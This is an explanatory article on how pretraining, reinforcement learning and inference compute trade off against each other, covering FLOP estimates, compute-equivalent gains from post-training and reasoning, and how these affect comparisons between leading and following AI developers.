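# Exchange rates between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

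## What is an exchange rate between kinds of AI compute?

Developers of large language models use computation (compute) mainly to pretrain a model on a very large body of text, improve it by reinforcement learning (RL), and run the finished model to answer requests (inference). More compute for any of the three tends to raise performance, though not by the same amount. An exchange rate between two kinds of compute is the increase in one that gives the same performance gain as a given increase in the other. These rates matter when comparing companies or countries, because developers can divide their compute among the three uses quite differently.

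### FLOP, parameters and tokens

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have billions or more. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Parameters and tokens together give a good estimate of the FLOP. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some other number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training needs a further pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set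 out this count. With N for parameters and D for training tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same factors, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how models scale, also uses them.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines for AI providers. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and the guidelines put its training compute at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion). Running the model takes 2 × 3.8 billion, or 7.6 billion, FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 7.6 trillion FLOP. Training used as much compute as about ten billion such answers.

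The approximations assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the active parameters. The difference can be large. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Kimi K2 as having a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

They also leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the tokens before it. That part grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it equals the 2 × N term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model). Their texts were 1,024 tokens long, so the omission hardly mattered. For a model of the same design with a width of 8,192, the two terms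 would be equal at about 98,000 tokens, and at 30,000 tokens the omitted part would add about 30%. The simple rule therefore undercounts compute somewhat for models that reason at great length.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of its training text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. When prompted about who was US president in 2006, it produces George W. Bush's name, followed by unrelated scraps of web text.

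Developers next put the base model through several stages of post-training. Some teach it the format and style of a helpful answer. Another stage, RL on tasks with checkable results, has come to use much more compute. The model writes several attempts, or rollouts, at each of many problems. A verifier checks each attempt, for instance by comparing its answer with the known one or by running a program against tests. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters towards the attempts that succeeded, and the cycle repeats. On the approximations above, each rollout token takes about 2 × N operations to generate and another 6 × N if the developer trains on it. RL therefore includes a good deal of inference, although it is part of training.

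Inference proper begins when the model goes into use. A developer or user can also use more compute at this stage to improve performance, by letting the model write a longer chain of thought before it answers or by sampling several answers and choosing among them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares training with giving an employee more years of education, and inference with giving the same employee more time for each task.

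The comparison also reflects how often each kind of compute is used. Pretraining and RL happen once per model, however many people use it, while inference happens at every use. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the first reasoning models needed only about 1% more training compute than their base models. But most of their headline gains came with answers that used around 30 times as much inference compute. If the model in the example above reasoned for 30,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its total inference compute would match its training compute after about 330 million answers instead of ten billion.

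"Inference compute" can mean compute per task or fleet compute, and comparisons between developers need to distinguish the two. Compute per task is the amount a model uses for one answer, and it affects how good that answer is. Fleet compute is the total used for all answers, so it equals compute per task times the number of tasks. A developer with a fixed fleet can therefore increase compute per task only by serving fewer tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, gives the example of a model that needs 100 times the inference compute per task, which means the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. A developer with a tenth of its rival's inference chips can match the rival's compute per task if it serves a tenth as many tasks.

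### Log slopes and equal-performance curves

Charts of AI performance usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Many results on such a chart lie close to a straight line. The steepness of that line, called the log slope, is the performance gained per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line on this kind of chart means sharply diminishing returns. If the first tenfold increase adds 30 points to a test score, the next 30 points take another tenfold increase, so gaining all 60 takes 100 times the original compute. The line cannot stay straight forever, because no score exceeds 100%. The full curve is S-shaped, and Forethought observes that the part that looks straight usually runs from a score of about 20% to about 80%.

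Suppose that a tenfold increase in inference compute per task adds 30 points to a score and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15. To gain 30 points through RL, the developer needs two tenfold increases. The exchange rate is therefore two orders of magnitude of RL compute for one of inference compute, which is the ratio of the two slopes, 30/15.

The exchange rate can be shown on a graph with inference compute per task on the horizontal axis and RL compute on the vertical axis, both in OOM. From a point where the model scores 50%, moving one OOM to the right raises the score to 80%, and then moving two OOM down returns it to 50%. The starting and ending points are on the same equal-performance curve, which contains every combination of the two inputs that scores 50%. With constant slopes, the curve is a straight line that drops two OOM for every OOM it moves to the right. The combinations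 that score 60% form a parallel line further up and to the right.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) measured these curves for several techniques and found that each technique allows an exchange only over a limited span. Beyond that span the curve becomes flat or vertical, meaning that more of one input no longer replaces any of the other, and in some cases it bends back. The curve for model size bends back, for example. A larger model uses more inference compute per token, but on a fixed training budget it is also trained on fewer tokens, since D is the budget divided by 6 × N. Past some size the model gets worse, and only more training compute can restore the score. The paper therefore uses a marginal exchange rate, the slope of the curve at one point, and treats an exchange as efficient only where that rate is better than six to one.

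An exchange rate therefore has to be stated for a particular starting point, task and method. Unlike the slopes it is calculated from, it doesn't depend on the scale used for the test score. Converting scores to odds of success, for example, changes both slopes but not the equal-performance curve, because combinations of compute that scored equally before still do. But both slopes have to come from the same test and the same part of its range.

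The illustrative slopes are close to a real case. OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model. Ord read them as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, and that 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. These figures come from one developer and one kind of test, so they are more useful as an illustration of an exchange rate than as an estimate of it.

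### A rate in multiples is not a rate in FLOP

An exchange rate between kinds of compute is an exponent, whereas a currency exchange rate is a multiplier. If one order of magnitude more inference compute is worth two orders of magnitude more RL compute, then tripling inference compute is worth a ninefold (3²) increase in RL compute, and a hundredfold increase is worth a 10,000-fold (100²) increase. The rate relates multiples of what a developer already uses, and the compute needed for a given multiple depends on the starting amount.

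If performance is b × log C, where C is the compute used so far and log is the natural logarithm, the next FLOP adds b/C, so the gain is larger when the slope b is large and smaller when much compute has already been used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance rises 30 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute and 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and that a developer has used 100 units on pretraining and 1 on RL. One more unit of pretraining is a 1% increase and adds about 0.13 points. One more unit of RL doubles the RL compute and adds about 4.5 points, even though RL has half the slope. RL remains the better use of the next unit until the developer has used 50 units on it, where 15/50 equals 30/100.

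Ord uses this to explain why scaling up RL seemed to take so little compute at first. If RL compute grows tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

The conversion into FLOP between training and inference also depends on how much people use the model. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model, doubling the training run takes as much compute as doubling the length of ten billion short answers. A developer that expects a trillion answers should lean towards more training, while one that needs a few thousand very good answers should lean towards more inference, even if the exchange rate in multiples is the same for both.

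FLOP and chips are not interchangeable either, because chips rarely run at full speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. These figures are assumptions, and the two RL ranges differ by a factor of two or more, but it is clear enough that an hour on the same chip delivers fewer FLOP in RL than in pretraining.

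### What a 10:1 ratio leaves open

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. Leaving aside research experiments, they might divide this compute as follows (again with invented numbers).

| Use | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap in OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 30 | 4 | 7.5:1 | 0.9 |
| RL | 10 | 4 | 2.5:1 | 0.4 |
| Inference, whole fleet | 60 | 2 | 30:1 | 1.5 |
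| Total | 100 | 10 | 10:1 | 1.0 |

None of the three ratios is 10:1. The largest gap is in the fleet, and the follower could make up for it entirely by serving fewer customers, without making any single answer worse. The RL gap is small in OOM and, if RL has a low log slope, even smaller in performance. Combining the rows into a single capability gap requires an exchange rate for each.

Frontier AI developers divide their compute differently. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.19 million, a ratio of roughly 1.5:1. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference that year. For Anthropic, Epoch AI draws on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training and $2.7 billion on inference,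 or 60% to 40%. Applying those shares to the chip totals gives an OpenAI-to-Anthropic ratio of about 1.2:1 in R&D and 1.8:1 in inference. These ratios are rough because the shares cover a whole year while the chip totals are for year-end, and the uncertainty ranges for the two totals overlap.

The contrast is sharper with a small follower such as MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at $5 billion in 2024 and MiniMax's at $141 million over the year to September 2025, a ratio of about 35:1. They estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's, so the ratio for final runs alone is about 15:1. Much of MiniMax's share comes from Hailuo, a video model whose cost is uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12% and the ratio rises to about 28:1. These ratios compare spending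 in different periods, and none of them separates pretraining from RL.

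## How much training compute is a post-training improvement worth?

Developers can often improve a model after pretraining with little extra compute, for example by teaching it to use a calculator or to reason before it answers. Comparing two developers' training compute misses these gains. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score by the same amount.

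### How to calculate the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure and defined it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model with training compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the improvement would reach the higher score.
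4. Divide C′ by C.

For the third step, researchers fit a curve of score against training compute to several unimproved models, ideally from one family. In an invented example, these models score 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 50% at 10²⁵, 75% at 10²⁶ and 90% at 10²⁷. On this S-shaped curve, every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A developer takes the 10²⁵ model and post-trains it until it scores 75%. The curve reaches 75% at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the CEG is 10.

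The CEG depends heavily on the curve. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubled the odds, the same rise from 50% to 75% would have a CEG of 38. Small score differences near the top of the scale also matter. On the original curve, a post-trained score of 90% gives a CEG of 100, and 93% gives about 230.

Where the curve is nearly straight, dividing the points gained by the slope, measured in points per tenfold increase in compute, gives the CEG in orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues do this for a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on examples in which people had checked each reasoning step, instead of only the final answer, added about 8 points. About 200 times more pretraining compute added 20 points, so the CEG is 200 to the power of 8/20, or roughly 8.

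There are often too few models to fit a curve, so Davidson and colleagues look for a small model with the improvement that beats a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

### Cheap techniques with large gains

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results and ran no experiments of their own. The results covered five types of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). Most techniques had a CEG above 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

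| Type | Example | CEG | One-time cost, share of pretraining compute | Inference compute per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a search program for agents | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | Verifier that rates 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
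| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call five tools, including a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. But it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) therefore ranges from about 1 to more than 20, depending on the task.

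The verifier result came from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that took about 26 times as much compute to train. The method uses 200 times the inference compute, so much of this gain comes from substituting inference compute for training compute.

These figures are probably overestimates. When a benchmark offered several estimates, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to test it on tasks where it works well. Some of the comparison models were also too large for the amount of text they were trained on, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with a different model family that probably had less of this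 problem. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than the original ones, which may explain part of the drop. A CEG of 5 to 20 therefore better describes the gain on tasks that suit a technique than a general increase in capability.

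### Reasoning models

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to models that reason at length before answering. They asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they took to be its reasoning counterpart. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the CEG was about 9.

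Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other versions of o1 and its successor o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an optional extended thinking mode. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

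Ho and Berg thought this gain was plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the Transformer's CEG at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The ranges on the two estimates are too wide to tell which gain was larger.

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in Epoch AI's collection. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, while most of the others showed a gain of more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped a great deal on Mock AIME but hardly at all on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. One likely reason is that a program can easily check a mathematical answer, which gives RL a clear signal. One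 exception is AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, where o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which probably had more training compute. Since benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, the share of real work that gains nothing from reasoning may well exceed a tenth.

Later models show similar differences between tasks. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that post-training a small reasoning model with a short RL stage added 20 to 30 points on AIME-like mathematics tests, about 10 on a coding test and less on many others. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that reasoning versions usually beat the ordinary versions of the same models. The exception was the Ministral family, whose reasoning versions did worse on almost every dataset, so their CEG on those datasets would be below 1.

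*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models scored close to the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and a test of following instructions. A developer that trails in pretraining compute can therefore expect post-training to make up more of its deficit in mathematics than in knowledge.

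### Better training or longer thinking?

Reasoning models improve partly because RL changes their parameters and partly because they write more tokens before answering. Epoch AI and Toby Ord used the same Claude data to separate the two effects and reached different answers.

Ho and Berg treated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off as the effect of training. They then divided the CEG of each version with extended thinking by that gain to get the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were about equal, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

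Ho and Berg note that some of the apparent training effect in this split comes from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord corrects for the difference in output length. He plots scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale and draws a line through the Claude 3.7 Sonnet results to estimate what this model would score if it wrote as little as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

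| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound, and it attributes more of the improvement to longer thinking. The exact shares are less certain, because his line extends to shorter answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, and on Mock AIME it comes close to zero, where a straight line no longer fits well. Ord says an S-shaped curve would still leave the training effect clearly smaller. He also divides up percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg divide up multiples of compute. The resulting shares can differ even with identical data, because gaining a point takes more compute on some parts of the curve than on others.

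The order of the steps also matters. Ord points out that RL taught the model to make good use of long chains of thought. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained nothing from writing more, adding length first would have contributed nothing on MATH, and all 34 points would be credited to RL. Adding RL first gives Ord's division of 6 points for RL and 28 for length.

A follower needs both the RL and the inference compute to get the full improvement. On Ord's figures, if it copied the training method but kept its answers at the old length, it would gain 6 of the 34 points on MATH. Gaining all 34 would require answers up to 30 times as long.

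### Weak points of the estimates

A reasoning model's CEG depends on its token budget, since longer output contributes so much. In Epoch AI's data, versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to have larger CEGs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of inference compute instead of as one score at a fixed budget. CEGs calculated from such scores should be reported that way too.

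The model pairs are partly guesses. Ho and Berg think OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case comparing o3 with GPT-4o attributes gains from other improvements to reasoning. They paired the two Claude models because Anthropic described the newer one, without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of the older. If Anthropic also made other changes, the effect of RL at equal length is even smaller than Ord's figures suggest.

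Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. DeepSeek also trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, so V3 is not a clean baseline for measuring what reasoning adds.

Davidson and colleagues give an example of how fragile a fit to few data points can be. On a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute, and the LATS program scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent. Extrapolating a straight line through the two GPT models gives a CEG of about 400 for the 39-point gain. If the GPT models had differed by 20 points instead of 15, the CEG would have been about 90.

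The curve for reasoning models may also be too steep. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but a simple fit attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of extra compute and so understates the CEG of reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues' figures are biased upward.

A large CEG can correspond to a training run that no developer could carry out. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6 trillion tokens and a run 100 times larger needs about 63 trillion. Epoch AI doubts that there is enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than the largest recent ones. At that scale, the CEG can still be used to rank improvements, but a leading developer could not get the equivalent gain from more pretraining.

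Finally, a high CEG can mean that pretraining barely helps on a test. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points, an improvement of 4 points has a CEG of 100. The highest CEG in Davidson and colleagues' paper is for Minerva with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. A straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1.2 million on a set of contest problems but only 6 on an easier mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted values implausibly high.

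Better estimates have been slow to appear. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, still lists the 2023 and 2025 studies for post-training, along with an informal figure from Anthropic of threefold progress a year. Its author, Ho, says there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. As of mid-September 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, included no newer CEG for reasoning models. The tenfold estimate therefore describes the first reasoning models, from 2024 and early 2025, and may not hold for later ones.

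Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how post-training gains change over time. They fitted curves to the best post-trained scores at each level of pretraining compute, then checked the curves against later models. The curves still fit well on four of six tests, but newer models kept exceeding them in mathematics. GPQA was one of the four stable tests, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gain from reasoning. However, the fits covered open-weight models up to March 2025, all scored through one leaderboard's procedure, and may not reflect what models can do with long reasoning.

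### What a follower gains

Suppose that a leader has trained its model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴. A new technique has a CEG of 10 at both scales and costs almost nothing. The invented curve from earlier then gives these scores:

| Who uses the technique | Leader's score | Follower's score | Ratio of effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% | 25% | 10:1 |
| Both | 75% | 50% | 10:1 |
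| Leader only | 75% | 25% | 100:1 |
| Follower only | 50% | 50% | 1:1 |

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a leading developer has ten times the effective compute of a follower, and a post-training technique that takes little compute to apply is worth a tenfold increase. If both developers use the technique, the follower reaches the leader's old score but still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. A technique that everyone uses therefore lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability without narrowing the gap. A technique that only one developer has can widen or close the gap until the other adopts it.

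*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar pattern in the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers was worth a 7.5-fold increase in training compute over that period. Among major developers, shared and company-specific methods together cut the compute needed to reach one fairly low score by a factor of 50. But training compute for the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 and accounted for 80% to 90% of their performance.

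Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient major developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. But efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between models from the same developer, even after excluding the most and least efficient tenths of models. These ratios also reflect better pretraining data and learning from other models' outputs, so they are broader than a CEG for post-training. Still, they show that a follower could in principle offset a tenfold compute deficit with better methods that the leader lacked.

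The figures in the table hold only if the technique is worth the same at every scale. If its value grows with training compute, even a technique that everyone uses widens the leader's advantage. For example, if the CEG is 3 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 30 at 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio of effective compute rises from 10:1 to 100:1.

The compute a technique saves also depends on which model is being matched. In this example, matching the leader's improved model without the technique would take 30 times the leader's compute. A follower may instead want to use the technique to match the leader's old model. If the CEG grows in proportion to compute between the two scales, the follower needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leader used only about 5.5 times as much.

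There is some evidence that gains grow with scale. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. In small pretraining experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target performance rose. Some other changes, such as a better optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), gave the same gain at every scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with more pretraining kept their lead after fine-tuning on puzzles, though these experiments were also small.

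In Mertens and colleagues' data, developers of smaller models got more from their compute, but the result was not statistically significant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also considered whether efficiency gains depend on scale, but had too little data to test this in detail. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still trains models much larger than GPT-2, so reasoning training should work on them. No one has measured how much more the same training is worth to the leader.

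## How much inference compute replaces training compute?

Instead of doing a larger training run, a developer can have its existing model use more inference compute on each task. By most estimates, matching the effect of 10x more training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per task. This works only over a limited range, and on some tasks it doesn't work at all. Nearly all of these estimates are for pretraining compute, and RL compute has a separate exchange rate.

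### How a model uses extra inference compute

A longer chain of thought adds compute, and it also records intermediate results that the model can use in later steps.

When a developer samples several answers, a program can sometimes identify a correct one. Otherwise the developer has to rely on a majority vote or a verifier model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

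Tree search mixes the two approaches. The model starts several partial solutions, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only the promising ones.

A developer can also replace inference compute with training compute, by using extra training to get a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run.

### Early measurements

The first clean measurement of the trade-off between training and inference compute came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a tree search that runs the network once per position. During training, the search covered 64 positions per move. Jones then varied this number from 1 to 512 and measured how well the programs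 played on a 9 × 9 board.

With ten times more training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. The exchange rate was about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute, and it held until the search was down to a single position, the minimum. Jones was surprised that so little compute at test time could replace so much in training. His eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

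Villalobos and Atkinson extended these experiments and found that the exchange rate depended on the players' strength. About 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute replaced one OOM of training compute among weak players, while 1.1 OOM of inference replaced 1.6 OOM of training among strong ones. Close to perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because only one combination of training and search could reach that level.

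They also studied AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, along with pruning (removing the least important parameters), chains of thought and changes in model size. From all of this they estimated what was possible relative to models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Change in inference compute per task | Change in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or narrow skills | 1 to 2 OOM more | About 1 OOM less |
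| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 2 to 3 OOM more | About 2 OOM less |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 5 to 6 OOM more | 3 to 4 OOM less |
| Most tasks, in the opposite direction | At least about 1 OOM less | 1 to 2 OOM more |

These are rules of thumb drawn from a small number of fitted curves. The estimate for tasks with easily checked answers is the weakest. It assumes that AlphaCode can test every program it writes, and it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it, partly because similar curves for mathematics problems flattened out. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, inference could replace at most 1 OOM of training compute, and this took 1.45 OOM more inference compute.

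The savings from different techniques can add up if the techniques work in different ways. In Hex, the savings from search and from changing the model's size were nearly additive. Villalobos and Atkinson still expected combinations to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude in training compute on tasks where answers can't be checked easily.

### Smaller models trained on more text

The cost of making a model smaller follows from a formula for its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, gives the loss as

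L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models of different sizes.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) sets the two exponents equal and estimates A at 521, B at 1,488 and both exponents at 0.353. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports treating them as nearly equal. The derivation then takes three steps:

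1. Find the best model for a given training budget. Since training compute is 6 × N × D, the budget fixes N × D and therefore the product of the size and text terms. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting the terms equal gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), or about 20 tokens per parameter.
2. Make the model s times smaller. If both terms were 1 unit before, the size term is now s^α units. To keep the loss unchanged, the text term has to fall to 2 − s^α units.
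3. Work out the cost. The number of tokens has to grow by a factor of (2 − s^α)^(−1/α), and training compute grows by that factor divided by s.

With the estimated constants, models with the same loss compare as follows:

| Model size and inference compute per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best for training alone) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 1/3 | 6 times | 2 times |
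| 1/4 | 17 times | 4 times |
| 1/5 | 60 times | 12 times |
| 1/6 | 420 times | 70 times |

Halving the model's size takes little extra training compute, but the amount needed soon rises as the model shrinks further. At about a seventh of the original size, s^α reaches 2, and no amount of training text can make up for the missing parameters. With the original Chinchilla constants, Villalobos and Atkinson found that cutting inference compute by 0.7 OOM required about 1.2 OOM more training compute, close to the values in the row for a fifth of the size (0.7 and 1.1).

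The rows near the bottom are the least reliable. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But constants estimated at ordinary ratios overstated the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes, so the training compute required is probably higher than the table shows. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found significantly different constants from the originals. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of large models poorly, and that the errors grow as it extrapolates further from the data.

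Developers nonetheless deliberately train past 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. On the figures above, halving a model's size adds 25% to training compute and halves inference compute. This reduces total compute if the larger model would have used more than half as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 7B on about 860.

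In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that changing a model's size could not save any training compute, because developers already trained at close to the minimum. That no longer holds if the leader overtrains. According to the formula, a follower could match the loss of a model trained on 860 tokens per parameter by training one 3.7 times larger on much less text. This would take less than a third of the leader's training compute, but generating each token would take 3.7 times as much compute. That could be worthwhile for a follower with few users.

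### Small models with many attempts

The loss formula assumes one pass per answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares model size with repeated attempts by giving a small model and a large one the same total compute. The researchers fine-tuned the small model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, to revise its own answers to high-school contest problems, and trained a verifier to score individual steps. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once.

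With the same training text, a model 14 times larger takes 14 times as much compute both to train and to run. The small model could use everything it saved as extra inference compute. How much that came to per answer depended on R, the ratio of lifetime inference tokens to pretraining tokens. For a model M times larger, the small model's allowance is M + 3(M − 1)/R times the compute of one of its own answers:

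| R | Small model's allowance, in its own single answers | In the larger model's single answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 |

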